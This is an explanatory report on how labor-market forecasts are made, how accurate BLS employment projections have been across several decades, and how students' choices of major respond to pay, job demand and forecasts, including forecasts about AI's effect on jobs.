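# How career choices respond to labor forecasts, and what it means for AI

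## What a labor forecast is and which choices it reaches

A labor forecast is an estimate of how many people will work in an occupation at some future date, how many it will need, or how much of its work machines will take over. Governments publish forecasts for hundreds of occupations, professional bodies publish them for their own fields, and well-known scientists and executives offer them in interviews. Their readers include students, parents, career counselors and the officials who decide which training programs to fund.

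A labor forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people may choose their careers in response to it. Suppose a health ministry estimates that a country will be 10,000 nurses short in ten years. If the estimate leads enough school-leavers into nursing, the shortage never happens and the forecast turns out wrong. Similarly, an estimate that software will soon do the work of an occupation may discourage students from entering it, and employers may then run short of people if the software comes late. Since 2022, forecasts that artificial intelligence will do people's jobs have reached a very large audience. They could affect many fields, including AI safety research, the technical and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

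### Four things that people call forecasts

An employment projection is an official estimate of how many people will work in an occupation at a future date, usually ten years ahead, under stated assumptions. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a new set every year. Its current career profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives projected employment growth of 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. In its handbook of methods, BLS calls such a figure "a projection and not a forecast" because it calculates what would happen if its assumptions held, rather than trying to predict what will happen. Few students choosing a degree are likely to make this distinction.

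A surplus or shortage forecast estimates whether a profession will have more or fewer trained people than jobs by a given year. It requires projections of both supply and demand. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a US health agency, makes both for doctors. Its *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025) projects a shortage of 141,160 full-time-equivalent physicians in 2038, while its *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected a shortage of 187,130 in 2037. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) expects a much smaller shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 by 2036, according to a journal article, *The National Physician Shortage* (2025). These estimates vary widely because a shortage is the difference between two large numbers. If a country will need 1.1 million doctors and have 1 million, it will be 100,000 short, and raising the supply estimate by 5 percent would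 halve that shortage. AAMC says it commissions its reports mainly to inform policies for training enough doctors, so it publishes its forecasts partly in the hope that others will act to prevent the shortage.

An AI-exposure score measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, not whether jobs will disappear. BLS introduced its own version in August 2026, which combines five outside sources, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three rate how well AI's abilities match an occupation's work, and two draw on records of what people do with the AI assistants Claude and Copilot. BLS ranked the occupations within each source, took the median rank for each of the two groups of sources, and sorted 831 occupations into four categories from "low" to "very high". The trade news site TechInformed reports that 206 of them, about a quarter, fall in the top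 category. Since the method only compares occupations with one another, some would rank near the top however weak or strong AI was. The three ratings of AI's abilities also cover only systems up to mid-2023.

An occupation can have high exposure and still be projected to grow. BLS places web developers in its "very high" exposure category, yet it projected that their number would grow by 7.5 percent from 2024 to 2034, more than twice the average for all occupations. BLS cautions that a category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline", but it also offers the categories as an aid to career planning, and a student who sees "very high" beside an occupation may well take it as a warning.

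Public predictions by prominent experts are the least rigorous of the four kinds of forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. He expected software to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Predictions like this usually come without a list of assumptions or a method that others could check. They are easy to repeat, and they include advice, which official statisticians avoid.

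### How BLS builds a ten-year projection

BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* lays out the agency's six steps in order. Each later step uses the results of the one before it, and BLS may repeat the sequence until the results are consistent.

1. Labor force. BLS takes the Census Bureau's population projections, divides people by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and multiplies each group by the share of it that BLS expects to be working or looking for work.
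2. Whole economy. The labor force goes into a large economic model, which BLS licenses from S&P Global, along with assumptions about energy prices, taxes and interest rates. The model produces total output for the target year.
3. Final demand. BLS divides that output by buyer (consumers, businesses, governments, foreigners) and by type of product.
4. Industry output. A car sold to a household also requires steel, freight and accounting. BLS uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how much every industry must produce.
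5. Industry employment. From past relationships between output, wages and hours, BLS estimates the hours of work each industry will need, and converts the hours into jobs.
6. Occupations. BLS divides each industry's jobs among occupations according to its staffing pattern, meaning the share of the industry's workers in each occupation. Its economists adjust the shares after reading research and news, interviewing experts and studying past data.

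The last step amounts to a sum over all industries:

jobs in an occupation = sum of (jobs in each industry × the occupation's share of that industry)

New technology can enter through either factor. Suppose an industry with 1 million workers employs 100,000 bookkeepers, a share of 10 percent. If BLS expects the industry to grow to 1.1 million workers while software cuts the bookkeepers' share to 8 percent, it will project 88,000 bookkeepers, a fall of 12 percent in a growing industry. Much depends on the judgment of the economists who set the new share. They revise it every year, sometimes by a lot. In the 2024–34 round BLS had software developers growing by 15.8 percent, to 1.96 million; in the 2025–35 round it has them growing by 10 percent, to 1.89 million. (The agency scores its old projections against a simple model that holds each occupation's share of total employment fixed, by the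 procedure in BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*.)

Nobody can know ten years ahead whether 2035 will be a boom year or a slump, so BLS assumes full employment in the target year, meaning that the only people out of work are between jobs or lack the skills employers want. This keeps the business cycle out of the projected level and leaves the slower changes that matter more for a career, such as an aging population. But the starting year is a real year and may be a bad one. In its 2010 projections, BLS had construction and computer occupations both growing by about 2 percent a year until 2020. Construction employment in 2010 was at 76 percent of its 2006 level, and ten years of that growth would have brought it back only to 93 percent. The computer occupations had already passed their 2006 level. A student comparing only the growth rates could not have told that construction was recovering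 while the computer occupations were expanding.

The full-employment assumption also explains why BLS projects no shortages. Total employment in the target year is roughly the labor force minus people between jobs, so a larger labor force automatically means more projected jobs. In its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, BLS answers "No" to whether it projects shortages or surpluses. Commentators have still tried to derive a shortage by subtracting the projected labor force from projected employment. In the 2002–12 round, for example, BLS projected 165.3 million jobs and a labor force of 162.3 million. The difference of 3 million is not a shortage, because BLS measures employment in jobs and the labor force in people, and some people hold two jobs.

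The information gap is larger for single occupations. BLS acknowledges in its *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not project supply. Its forecast of 10 percent growth for software workers does not count the students now taking computer science, and would be the same if graduates outnumbered vacancies three to one. In effect, BLS assumes that people will turn up for whatever jobs there are. Whether too many or too few do depends on the supply response, the change in the number of people entering a field after a change in pay, hiring or forecasts.

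The same assumption limits what anyone can learn about AI from the totals. In BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), the August release, total employment grows from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, or 3.5 percent, after growing 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) contrasted these figures with "talk of an AI job apocalypse" and called the picture more nuanced. That is fair for particular occupations, since BLS expects office and administrative work to lose 752,100 jobs, partly to automation, and professional and technical services to gain 926,700, partly from demand for AI. But the total could not have shown mass unemployment, whatever BLS thought about AI. The agency notes that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its projections would show higher output but the same number of jobs.

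BLS also assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. It considered allowing for faster progress but decided against it because it has no data on which industries would gain most. The agency warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

### Why a shrinking occupation still has openings

Growth is a poor guide to how many newcomers an occupation will take. Most vacancies arise because someone has left, and BLS publishes a separate figure that includes them. BLS's *Employment Projections concepts* gives the formula:

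yearly openings = (net change in jobs over the decade + workers leaving the occupation for good over the decade) ÷ 10

Leavers include people who stop working, such as retirees, and people who move to a different occupation. Someone who changes employers within the same occupation does not count, because the occupation has not lost a worker. For 2024–34, BLS projected 18.9 million openings a year across the economy, of which 18.3 million, or 97 percent, came from leavers. It projected that computer programmers, whom it counts separately from software developers, would lose about 7,200 jobs over the decade but still have 5,500 openings a year.

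Fast growth can also mean few jobs. In the 2025–35 projections, employment grows by 36.5 percent for solar panel installers and 29.5 percent for wind turbine technicians, but the two occupations together add fewer than 15,000 jobs in ten years. Home health and personal care aides add 847,300. A list of the fastest-growing occupations therefore tends to feature small ones, and openings are a better guide for a student who wants to know the chance of getting in. Experienced people from related occupations fill many of those openings, however, which leaves fewer for new graduates.

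### When people choose, and how long training takes

A forecast can affect the supply of workers only when someone is in a position to act on it. Most people are in that position a few times in life, and each choice has its own training lag, the time between choosing a field and being able to work in it.

| Choice | Typical training lag | Ready for work if the choice falls in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
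| College major | Two to four years | 2028–2030 |
| Apprenticeship, e.g. as an electrician | Four to five years | 2030–2031 |
| Master's degree | One to two years | 2027–2028 |
| Doctorate | Five years or more | 2031 or later |
| Medical school, then a specialty | Seven to eleven years | 2033–2037 |
| Medical specialty, at the end of medical school | Three to seven years | 2029–2033 |
| New occupation close to the old one | Little or none | 2026 |

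Doctors take the longest to train. Their residency, the paid hospital training after medical school, lasts three to seven years depending on the specialty, according to AMGA (2026), a trade association for medical groups. A shortfall in new radiologists is hard to fill quickly because anyone who could fill it had to start training years earlier. Workers who already have most of the skills for a new occupation can switch fastest. For example, BLS says an economist generally needs no further education to become a budget analyst, while someone new to the workforce would need a bachelor's degree. How fast a field can recover from a bad forecast therefore depends partly on how many people in other occupations already have most of the skills it needs.

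BLS publishes figures only for the final year of each ten-year projection. A student who picks a major in 2026 will look for work around 2030, a year BLS has no figure for, and will then work until perhaps 2070, which is beyond anyone's forecast.

Forecasts also affect people who never read them. State workforce agencies build their own projections from the national ones, and policymakers use both to decide which training to fund and which courses to offer. If a state closes a training program because the occupation has a weak outlook, fewer people will enter that occupation even if every applicant ignores the forecast.

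### The signals a chooser may follow

Someone choosing a field can use other information besides forecasts. The most concrete is what the job pays this year and whether last year's graduates found work. A student who relies on this is assuming that the market will be much the same when the training ends. A forecast is an estimate of that later market, and it may conflict with current conditions, as when an expert predicts the end of an occupation that is still hiring and paying well. What people hear from friends, family and the news often mixes current conditions with forecasts. An uncle who says that computing is finished may have read a prediction about AI, or may know a programmer who lost a job.

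In practice, it is hard to tell whether students are responding to forecasts or to pay and hiring. The BLS profile for software workers shows median pay of $134,040 and projected growth of 10 percent in the same box, so a student who reads it and enrolls in computer science could be responding to either number. BLS also builds its projections largely from past trends, so occupations that have been hiring heavily tend to get good outlooks. If enrollment rises in fields with high projected growth, students may simply have noticed the hiring. Better evidence comes from cases in which a forecast changed while pay and hiring did not, or from experiments in which researchers give labor-market information to some students but not others.

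What anyone can do about a shortage also depends on which signal people followed. Better information might bring some students back to a field if a mistaken prediction frightened them away, but it would not if they left because employers had stopped hiring.

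## How accurate official employment projections have been

A student who relies on an official outlook will not learn whether it was right until well into a career. BLS compares its old projections with actual outcomes after the target year has passed, and outside economists have evaluated projections going back to the 1960s. How good the record looks depends largely on how accuracy is defined.

### Direction, size and the naive guess

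The easiest test is whether an occupation grew when BLS projected growth and shrank when BLS projected decline. A harder test is how close the projected number was. BLS usually measures this with absolute percent error, which is the gap between projected and actual employment, in either direction, divided by actual employment. If BLS projects 120,000 chemists and there turn out to be 100,000, the error is 20 percent.

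A simple guess might have scored as well on either test, so BLS also compares its projections with one in which every occupation keeps its initial share of all jobs. The comparison uses shares instead of numbers of jobs so that an unexpected recession, which reduces employment in most occupations at once, does not dominate the results.

The figures for professional workers, a group that included teachers, nurses and engineers, illustrate the calculation. They come from *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003), a review by two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

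| | Professional jobs | All jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, actual | 14.57 million | 118.10 million | 12.33% |
| 2000, as BLS projected | 18.07 million | 136.21 million | 13.27% |
| 2000, actual | 20.36 million | 143.79 million | 14.16% |

BLS's error is 14.16 − 13.27 = 0.89 percentage points. That is about half the error of the naive guess, which would have left the share at 12.33 percent and been off by 1.83 points. BLS's projection for the group was still 2.3 million jobs too low. The overall score is the sum of these errors across all occupations, so a lower score is better. A misplaced job counts twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the occupation with too few, so a score of 20 means that about 10 percent of all jobs were projected in the wrong occupation.

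Whether an error matters also depends on who uses the projection. In Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri's *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (1997), Neal Rosenthal, who then ran the agency's projections office, suggested asking whether a perfect projection would have changed the user's decision. If BLS projects 30 percent growth and the outcome is 20 percent, the error doesn't affect someone who would have chosen the occupation at either rate. For students, then, the errors that matter are very large ones and those that get the direction of change wrong.

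### The 2014–24 projections

The latest review is BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24. BLS correctly projected whether employment would grow or decline in 19 of the 22 major occupational groups, or 86 percent. Only four groups shrank over the decade, so guessing that every group would grow would have been right for 18 of them, or 82 percent.

BLS was less accurate about the size of the growth. It projected average growth of 6.5 percent, but the actual figure was 12.9 percent. The agency attributes the gap to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the COVID-19 pandemic. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency projected 149.1 million nonfarm wage and salary jobs for 2024, and there were 158.6 million. Extending the linear trend from the ten years before 2014 would have given only 137.9 million, but that was an easy benchmark to beat because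 those years included a deep recession. Projections for some industries were far off. BLS projected 4.8 million jobs in transportation and warehousing, and there were 6.7 million. It projected 924,000 in mining, and there were 586,000.

Comparing shares of employment leaves out the error in total growth. Across detailed occupations, BLS's errors add up to 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the naive guess that nothing would change. This means that BLS put about 9.8 percent of jobs in the wrong occupation, and the naive guess about 10.6 percent. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the naive guess for 345. BLS's projections do contain information that the naive guess lacks, but six steps of modeling and a staff of specialists removed only about 7 percent of the error.

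That average hides large differences between fields, even related ones:

| Group | BLS's share error | Naive guess's share error |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Healthcare support | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Office and administrative support | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| Production | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Management | 2.17 | 2.11 |

The naive guess assumes that a group's share of jobs won't change, so its error equals the actual change. The share of healthcare practitioners, such as doctors and nurses, changed by 0.55 percentage points, and BLS's projection was off by 0.04 points, or about 70,000 jobs in an economy of 170 million. The share of healthcare support workers, such as aides and assistants, barely changed, but BLS had projected a sizable change and was off by 0.46 points, or about 780,000 jobs. Both groups depend on demand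 for health care, so a good estimate of that demand is not enough to predict which health workers employers will hire.

BLS's advantage also disappears in occupations that typically require a doctoral or professional degree, which take the longest to train for. The naive guess was slightly closer for these jobs, with an error of 0.39 against 0.42 for BLS. BLS had been slightly ahead in the 2012–22 round, 0.32 against 0.33, so the fairest reading is a tie. People entering these occupations commit furthest ahead and have the most use for a ten-year projection, but for them the BLS projections have been about as accurate as assuming no change.

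### Earlier decades

BLS has published similar evaluations since the 1980s. The table below draws on Fullerton and colleagues for 1984–95, Alpert and Auyer for 1988–2000, and the agency's later evaluations, including its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2002–12 and the equivalents for 2008–18 and 2012–22. The share errors for 1988–2000 come from an outside assessment, Stekler and Thomas's *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (2005). They are doubled here because Stekler and Thomas count each misplaced job once, while BLS now counts it twice.

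| Period | Direction right | Growth projected | Growth, actual | Summed share error, BLS | Summed share error, naive guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–95 | over 70% | 15.0% | 21.8% | – | – |
| 1988–2000 | about 70% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 2002–12 | 84% | 14.8% | 0.9% | – | – |
| 2008–18 | 78% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 |

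The direction figures cover single occupations through 2008–18 and broader groups after that, so the last two are not strictly comparable with the rest. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data, so that decade is missing.

Most of the errors in BLS projections of overall employment growth come from the business cycle, which BLS does not try to predict. The largest error was for 2002–12. BLS projected 14.8 percent growth, but employment was still recovering from the 2007–09 recession and grew only 0.9 percent. The slump would have been the most important fact about the labor market for a student graduating in 2010, and no projection of this kind could have predicted it.

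The pattern is steadier for share errors, where BLS beat the naive guess by 4 to 9 percent in every round for which there is a figure.

Scores for predicting the direction of change overstate BLS's skill in the older rounds too, because most occupations grow in most decades. Of the 338 occupations that Alpert and Auyer reviewed, 232 grew between 1988 and 2000 and 106 shrank. BLS projected the direction correctly for 234, while a guess that every occupation would grow would have been right for 232. BLS was particularly poor at identifying occupations that would shrink. It foresaw only 32 of the 106 declines, and only 37 of 117 in the 1984–95 round, so a projection of growth did not reliably mean that an occupation was safe.

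People comparing careers usually want to know which will do better than the rest. BLS has reported that it correctly picked the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole 57 percent of the time in 2002–12 and 52 percent in 2008–18, which is little better than a coin toss. For broader occupational groups in 2012–22, the figure was 67 percent. The projections were also weak at the top of the list, where students are most likely to look. Stekler and Thomas found that only six of the 20 occupations BLS expected to grow fastest from 1988 to 2000 were among the 20 that did. Across all 338 occupations, the correlation between projected and actual growth rankings was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

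The career guides that most students see turn these numbers into phrases, which have been similarly accurate. BLS's *When the future becomes the past* looks back at six large occupations that the 1990–91 edition of its career handbook projected to grow "about as fast as average". Two did, one grew more slowly, two grew faster, and one, cashiers, grew much faster.

### How far off the numbers were

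Alpert and Auyer put the average error in an occupation's projected employment at 23.2 percent, close to the 24 percent that Fullerton and colleagues reported for 1984–95. (Stekler and Thomas give 45.2 percent for the same 338 occupations, but Alpert and Auyer list only 57 with errors above 40 percent, so the lower figure looks right.) Errors were largest for small occupations, averaging 32.7 percent for those with 25,000 to 49,999 workers, against 14.8 percent for those with more than 600,000. This makes the projections less useful to anyone interested in a small specialist field, and lists of fast-growing occupations include many small ones.

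BLS typically expects too little change. It projected that 11.5 percent of occupations would grow by more than 30 percent from 1988 to 2000, but nearly a third did, and more occupations shrank than it expected. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner 2024) argues that BLS still makes this mistake, often getting the direction right but underestimating changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In Heppner's most striking example, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, while BLS had projected 23 percent. Some of that growth may be reclassification, since the 2018 revision of the official occupation codes was the first to list data scientists separately. But an error that large goes well beyond relabeling, and Heppner notes that there were early signs of the demand.

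Economists have disagreed about whether a simpler method would have done better than BLS's. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, examined the projections BLS published in 1981. BLS had expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to account for 28 percent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990, but by 1989 they had accounted for 52 percent. It had expected machine operators, laborers, farm laborers and service workers to account for 34 percent of the growth, but they accounted for 9 percent. Bishop and Carter then extended each group's 1972 to 1980 trend in employment share to 1989. Their average error was 6.5 percent, about half of BLS's 13.3 percent. They blamed BLS for treating the mix of occupations within each industry as largely stable when it had been shifting for years.

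Stekler and Thomas got a different result for the following decade. They extended each major occupational group's 1976–88 growth to 2000 and found an average error of 13.8 percent, against 5.9 percent for BLS. For industries, the two methods were about equally accurate. They concluded that in most cases BLS had done about as well as simple extrapolation. Extending a trend works only when the trend lasts, as the shift toward skilled work did in the 1980s. A student in 1981 could not have known whether it would last, so the fact that extrapolation beat BLS once is poor evidence that students should use it instead.

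A projected total can also be accurate by luck, when errors cancel out. In 1989 BLS projected a labor force of 141.1 million for 2000, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas showed that the Census Bureau had underestimated the population, while BLS had overestimated the share of people who would be in the labor force. With the correct population, BLS's projection would have been 3.8 million too high.

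### Where the errors came from

A projection for an occupation combines the size of each industry with the occupation's share of that industry's workers. To find out which part caused more of the error, Alpert and Auyer recalculated the projections for 2000 twice, once with the true industry totals and once with the true shares. The shares caused more of the error in 54 percent of occupations, and the industry totals did in 21 percent. In the rest, the two contributed equally.

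BLS projected that the number of electrical and electronics engineers would rise by 40 percent from 1988 to 2000, but it fell by 16 percent. The error came mostly from misjudging what share of each industry's workers would be electrical engineers. With the correct shares, the projection would have been off by less than 5 percent, whereas with the correct industry totals it would still have been 63 percent too high. The error for aerospace engineers came mostly from expecting aerospace manufacturing to grow slightly, when it shrank by about 3.9 percent a year.

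Many of the wrong shares came from misjudging technology, and the errors went in both directions. BLS expected automation to limit growth in machine operators and laborers to 1.1 percent from 1988 to 2000, but their numbers grew by 13.6 percent. It also expected bar code readers to restrain the hiring of cashiers, whose numbers rose by 42.4 percent. But it underestimated the effect of office software on word processors and typists, projecting a 6.2 percent fall in an occupation that lost 51.1 percent of its jobs. The record therefore does not show that official statisticians generally overestimate or underestimate automation.

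Errors can also come from an outside forecast that BLS takes as given. For 1984–95, it projected that the number of college teachers would fall by 14 percent, because the Department of Education expected enrollment to drop as the population of 18- to 24-year-olds shrank. Instead, colleges admitted more older students, a larger share of young people enrolled, and the number of college teachers rose by 12 percent.

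### How BLS allows for AI

BLS treats AI much as it treated bar code readers and word processors. It changes an occupation's projection when it has convincing evidence that employers will need more or fewer of those workers, and otherwise assumes past trends will continue. According to BLS slides, its economists use AI-exposure scores to decide which occupations to study. They then assess whether AI will make those workers more productive, replace some of them, or create new demand for them, and adjust the projections conservatively.

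Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain the reasoning with cases from the 2023–33 projections. The article uses information available in June 2024, which is already old for this technology. The three BLS economists thought AI was well suited to much of software developers' work, but they also expected cheaper programming to increase demand for software, and businesses to need developers to build and maintain AI systems. They found no clear evidence that AI would reduce demand for developers more than these effects would increase it. BLS projected that the number of developers would grow 17.9 percent, from 1.69 million in 2023 to 2.00 million in 2033.

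BLS reached the opposite conclusion about insurance claims adjusters, projecting that their employment would fall 4.4 percent, from 345,200 to 330,000. Insurers already photograph damaged property with drones, and AI can use the photographs to make a first estimate of the payout, which used to be the adjuster's job. BLS saw no new source of demand to offset this. It projected similar declines for customer service representatives (5.0 percent) and medical transcriptionists (4.7 percent).

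Since then BLS has become less optimistic about software developers. Its latest round projects 10 percent growth from 2025 to 2035, which leaves fewer developers in 2035 than the 2023–33 round projected for 2033. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, an August 2026 BLS factsheet, the agency has made most of its AI-related changes in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services. BLS does not say there how much of the cut for developers is due to AI. In the same 2025–35 projections, BLS projects growth of 34.6 percent for data scientists and 7.3 percent for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole.

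This caution has some merit. In the 2010s, many commentators expected self-driving trucks to put drivers out of work. BLS judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay the trucks and did not adjust its projection. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. Machovec and colleagues also cite a case in which BLS did act early. When digital cameras began to replace film, it projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, before past data showed any decline. BLS was right to expect a decline, but employment fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800, so it had projected only about a third of the loss.

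BLS now projects small declines for adjusters and customer service workers. If it has underestimated change, as it usually does, the actual declines could be several times larger. Some occupations that it expects to shrink could also grow, as college teaching did between 1984 and 1995. In its latest release, BLS sensibly advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the projected changes rather than rely on precise values, but its own evaluations suggest that even relative size deserves only modest confidence. Those evaluations also cover decades when technology changed at roughly its historical pace, which BLS says its methods require. If AI changes work much faster than earlier technologies did, future errors will probably be at least as large as past ones.

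### What an accurate projection leaves out

Even if every BLS projection were correct, a student choosing a field would still lack much of the information that matters, including future pay. The projections cover the number of jobs but not wages, and employers can fill the same number of jobs at a high salary or a low one. The agency's career profiles list median pay, but only for current workers. An occupation could grow exactly as projected while its pay fell behind pay in other occupations.

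The projections also give little information about how hard it will be to get a job, because they do not separate entry-level jobs from jobs for people with ten years of experience. If an occupation grew by a projected 20 percent but all the new jobs were senior, the projection would be accurate and a new graduate would still struggle to find a first job.

BLS does not project the supply of workers, so its evaluations can find a projection perfectly accurate even when an occupation has a glut. If it projects 50,000 jobs in an occupation and there turn out to be exactly 50,000, the error is zero even if far more people trained for them, some perhaps because they had read the projection.

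## How students and workers respond to pay, hiring and information

Anyone using an official projection to tell whether a field is heading for a glut or a shortage must also estimate how many people will enter the field. Economists base this estimate on past behavior and usually express the supply response as an elasticity, the percentage change in entrants for each 1 percent change in a signal such as pay. If pay in a field rises by 10 percent and 5 percent more students enter it, the elasticity is 0.5.

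Comparing pay with the number of graduates year by year is a misleading way to judge whether students respond to pay, because graduates also affect pay. If high pay draws many students into a field, competition for jobs pushes pay down when they graduate. Pay is then low in a year with many graduates, which makes it look as if students ignore pay. Researchers therefore match graduates with pay in the year they chose their field, or look for changes in demand that the students could not have caused.

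### Engineers and foresight

Economists have studied the supply of engineers since the 1970s. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that enrollment was "remarkably sensitive to career prospects". The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter on a workshop about scientists and engineers, summarizes an earlier version of their model. It has four parts:

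1. Pay depends on how many engineers there are and on the demand for them, which rises with spending on research and development.
2. The number of new engineering students depends on the career earnings they expect, the attractions of other professions and the number who entered the year before.
3. The stock of engineers is last year's stock, minus those who left, plus new graduates.
4. Expected career earnings are the sum of expected pay in each future year, with distant years counting for less.

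A degree takes four years, so new students have to guess what they will earn after that. Ryoo and Rosen tested whether students go by current pay alone, past pay, future pay, or a mix of past and future pay, and concluded that they look ahead. In their model, a large number of students already in engineering school deters newcomers, who expect to compete with them for jobs, so the supply of engineers swings less than it would if everyone went by this year's pay. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, a Canadian study of scientists and engineers, also produced estimates that support the model.

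This is the best evidence that students act on expectations about the future, but it is indirect. Ryoo and Rosen had data on pay and enrollment, not on what students had read or believed. Students could behave as the model predicts without seeing a published forecast, by noticing crowded classes and assuming that a hiring trend will continue. Participants at the workshop also pointed out that students most need to know when demand will turn, and that a turning point shows up in the data only years later.

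### Pay, job advertisements and college majors

Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein (2015), in *Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?*, looked at all fields of study instead of one. They linked wages in each occupation to the majors that lead to it, for US degrees completed between 1982 and 2012. Completed majors were most closely related to wages three years earlier, which means that graduates had responded to pay as it stood when they were freshmen.

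Pay has a fairly weak effect on students' choices between broad groups of majors. *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice* (Huntington-Klein and Ackert, 2018) used five national surveys that followed young people through college, and sorted their majors into seven categories. The elasticity of major choice with respect to earnings was 0.44 for graduates born in 1950–56, 0.14 for 1957–65, 0.19 for 1972–75, 0.03 for 1981–85 and 0.26 for 1983–87. Huntington-Klein and Ackert conclude that students have become less responsive to pay since the 1970s. However, the last two groups overlap in birth years and have very different elasticities, so some of the variation probably comes from the surveys rather than the students. The broad categories also hide a lot of movement between majors. A switch from biology to computer science would not count, because both are in the science,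 technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) category.

Students seem to respond more strongly to the number of jobs. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) measured demand with about 153 million online job advertisements posted in the United States between 2010 and 2017. It also used a professional networking site to find where each college's graduates live. Graduates of a Baltimore college, for instance, often move to Washington or New York, so advertisements in those cities matter to its students too.

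Conzelmann and colleagues used national changes in industries to rule out the possibility that graduates were attracting the jobs. When the industries that employ chemists grow across the country, demand rises most for chemistry graduates of colleges whose alumni live where those industries cluster. One college's students did not cause the national growth, so any extra growth in its chemistry degrees is probably a response to demand. A 10 percent increase in demand led to about 13 percent more degrees, an elasticity of about 1.3. The response was larger over longer periods, up to a point, because students and colleges both take time to adjust.

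Some of the variation comes from how many places colleges can offer. Degrees rose most at less selective colleges, which Conzelmann and colleagues suggest have more spare places. In fields that are expensive to teach, the number of degrees did not respond over the period. Colleges met the extra demand mainly by hiring teachers off the tenure track and, apparently, by enlarging classes. A weak response in an expensive field can therefore mean that students wanted to enter but could not get a place.

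Local conditions can affect students before they reach college. In *Hometown Labor Markets and Degree Choice*, Mather and Smith (2024) used Texas records that follow students from school into work. They compared students from different commuting zones, the areas within which people typically travel to work, as local industries grew or shrank. Growth in jobs that use STEM skills affected the courses students took in their last year of high school and the majors they chose afterward. The response varied with how far back they measured the change in jobs, which suggests that some students had begun preparing before their final year. In their model of these choices, removing the option of a STEM-heavy final year reduced the number of STEM graduates by about 4.4 percent.

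### Biomedical doctorates

The response can be much larger in a narrow field. Between 1998 and 2004, Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from $13.7 billion to $28.1 billion. Jobs and relative pay for biomedical scientists rose. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, compared enrollment in biomedical graduate programs with scientists' pay, pay in alternative careers and NIH funding from 1999 to 2010.

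Blume-Kohout and Clack found that 1 percent higher pay went with about 3.4 percent more new students in the same year. At the period's average salary of about $74,700 and average intake of about 20,400, roughly $750 a year in extra pay went with nearly 700 extra students. This estimate rests on only 12 yearly observations, so its exact size is uncertain. They also found that each additional NIH-funded traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship brought in about one more new student that year.

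The funding result shows that enrollment can rise without students changing their views of their careers. University researchers with new grants needed assistants, and graduate students filled some of those positions. The funding that created jobs for trained scientists therefore also paid to train more of them. A biomedical doctorate typically takes more than five years, so the extra students graduated just as NIH funding stopped growing. Since 2006 the yearly number of new PhDs has generally exceeded the growth in related jobs. Economists call the resulting pattern of glut and shortage a cobweb cycle.

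### What recessions do to majors

A recession changes the outlook for every field at once. Blom, Cadena and Keys (2020), in *Investment over the Business Cycle*, used census survey records for more than 4.8 million US graduates who turned 20 between 1960 and 2013. They compared the share of graduates in each of 38 groups of majors with the national unemployment rate when those graduates were 20. They first removed each group's long-run trend so that slow changes, such as the growing number of women studying engineering, would not look like effects of unemployment.

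When unemployment rose by one percentage point, the changes in majors' shares of students added up to 4.2 points for women and 2.9 for men. (The 2015 version of the study gave 4.1 and 3.2, as Inside Higher Ed reported.) These totals count each switch twice, once in the major that lost a student and once in the major that gained one, so about 2 in 100 women and 1.5 in 100 men ended up in a different major. A typical recession raises unemployment by about three points, which would shift about 6 in 100 women and 4 in 100 men to a different major.

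Students mostly switched to majors with higher long-run pay. Women moved toward business, nursing and accounting, and men toward engineering, accounting and business, while both left education and sociology. Each extra point of unemployment raised the share of women choosing engineering by about 14 percent, although from a low base. The pattern was similar before and after 1980, and it reversed when unemployment fell. Students who switched later earned about as much as others in their new major, so they had not picked fields they couldn't handle. Blom and colleagues calculate that switching offset about a tenth of the damage from graduating in a recession.

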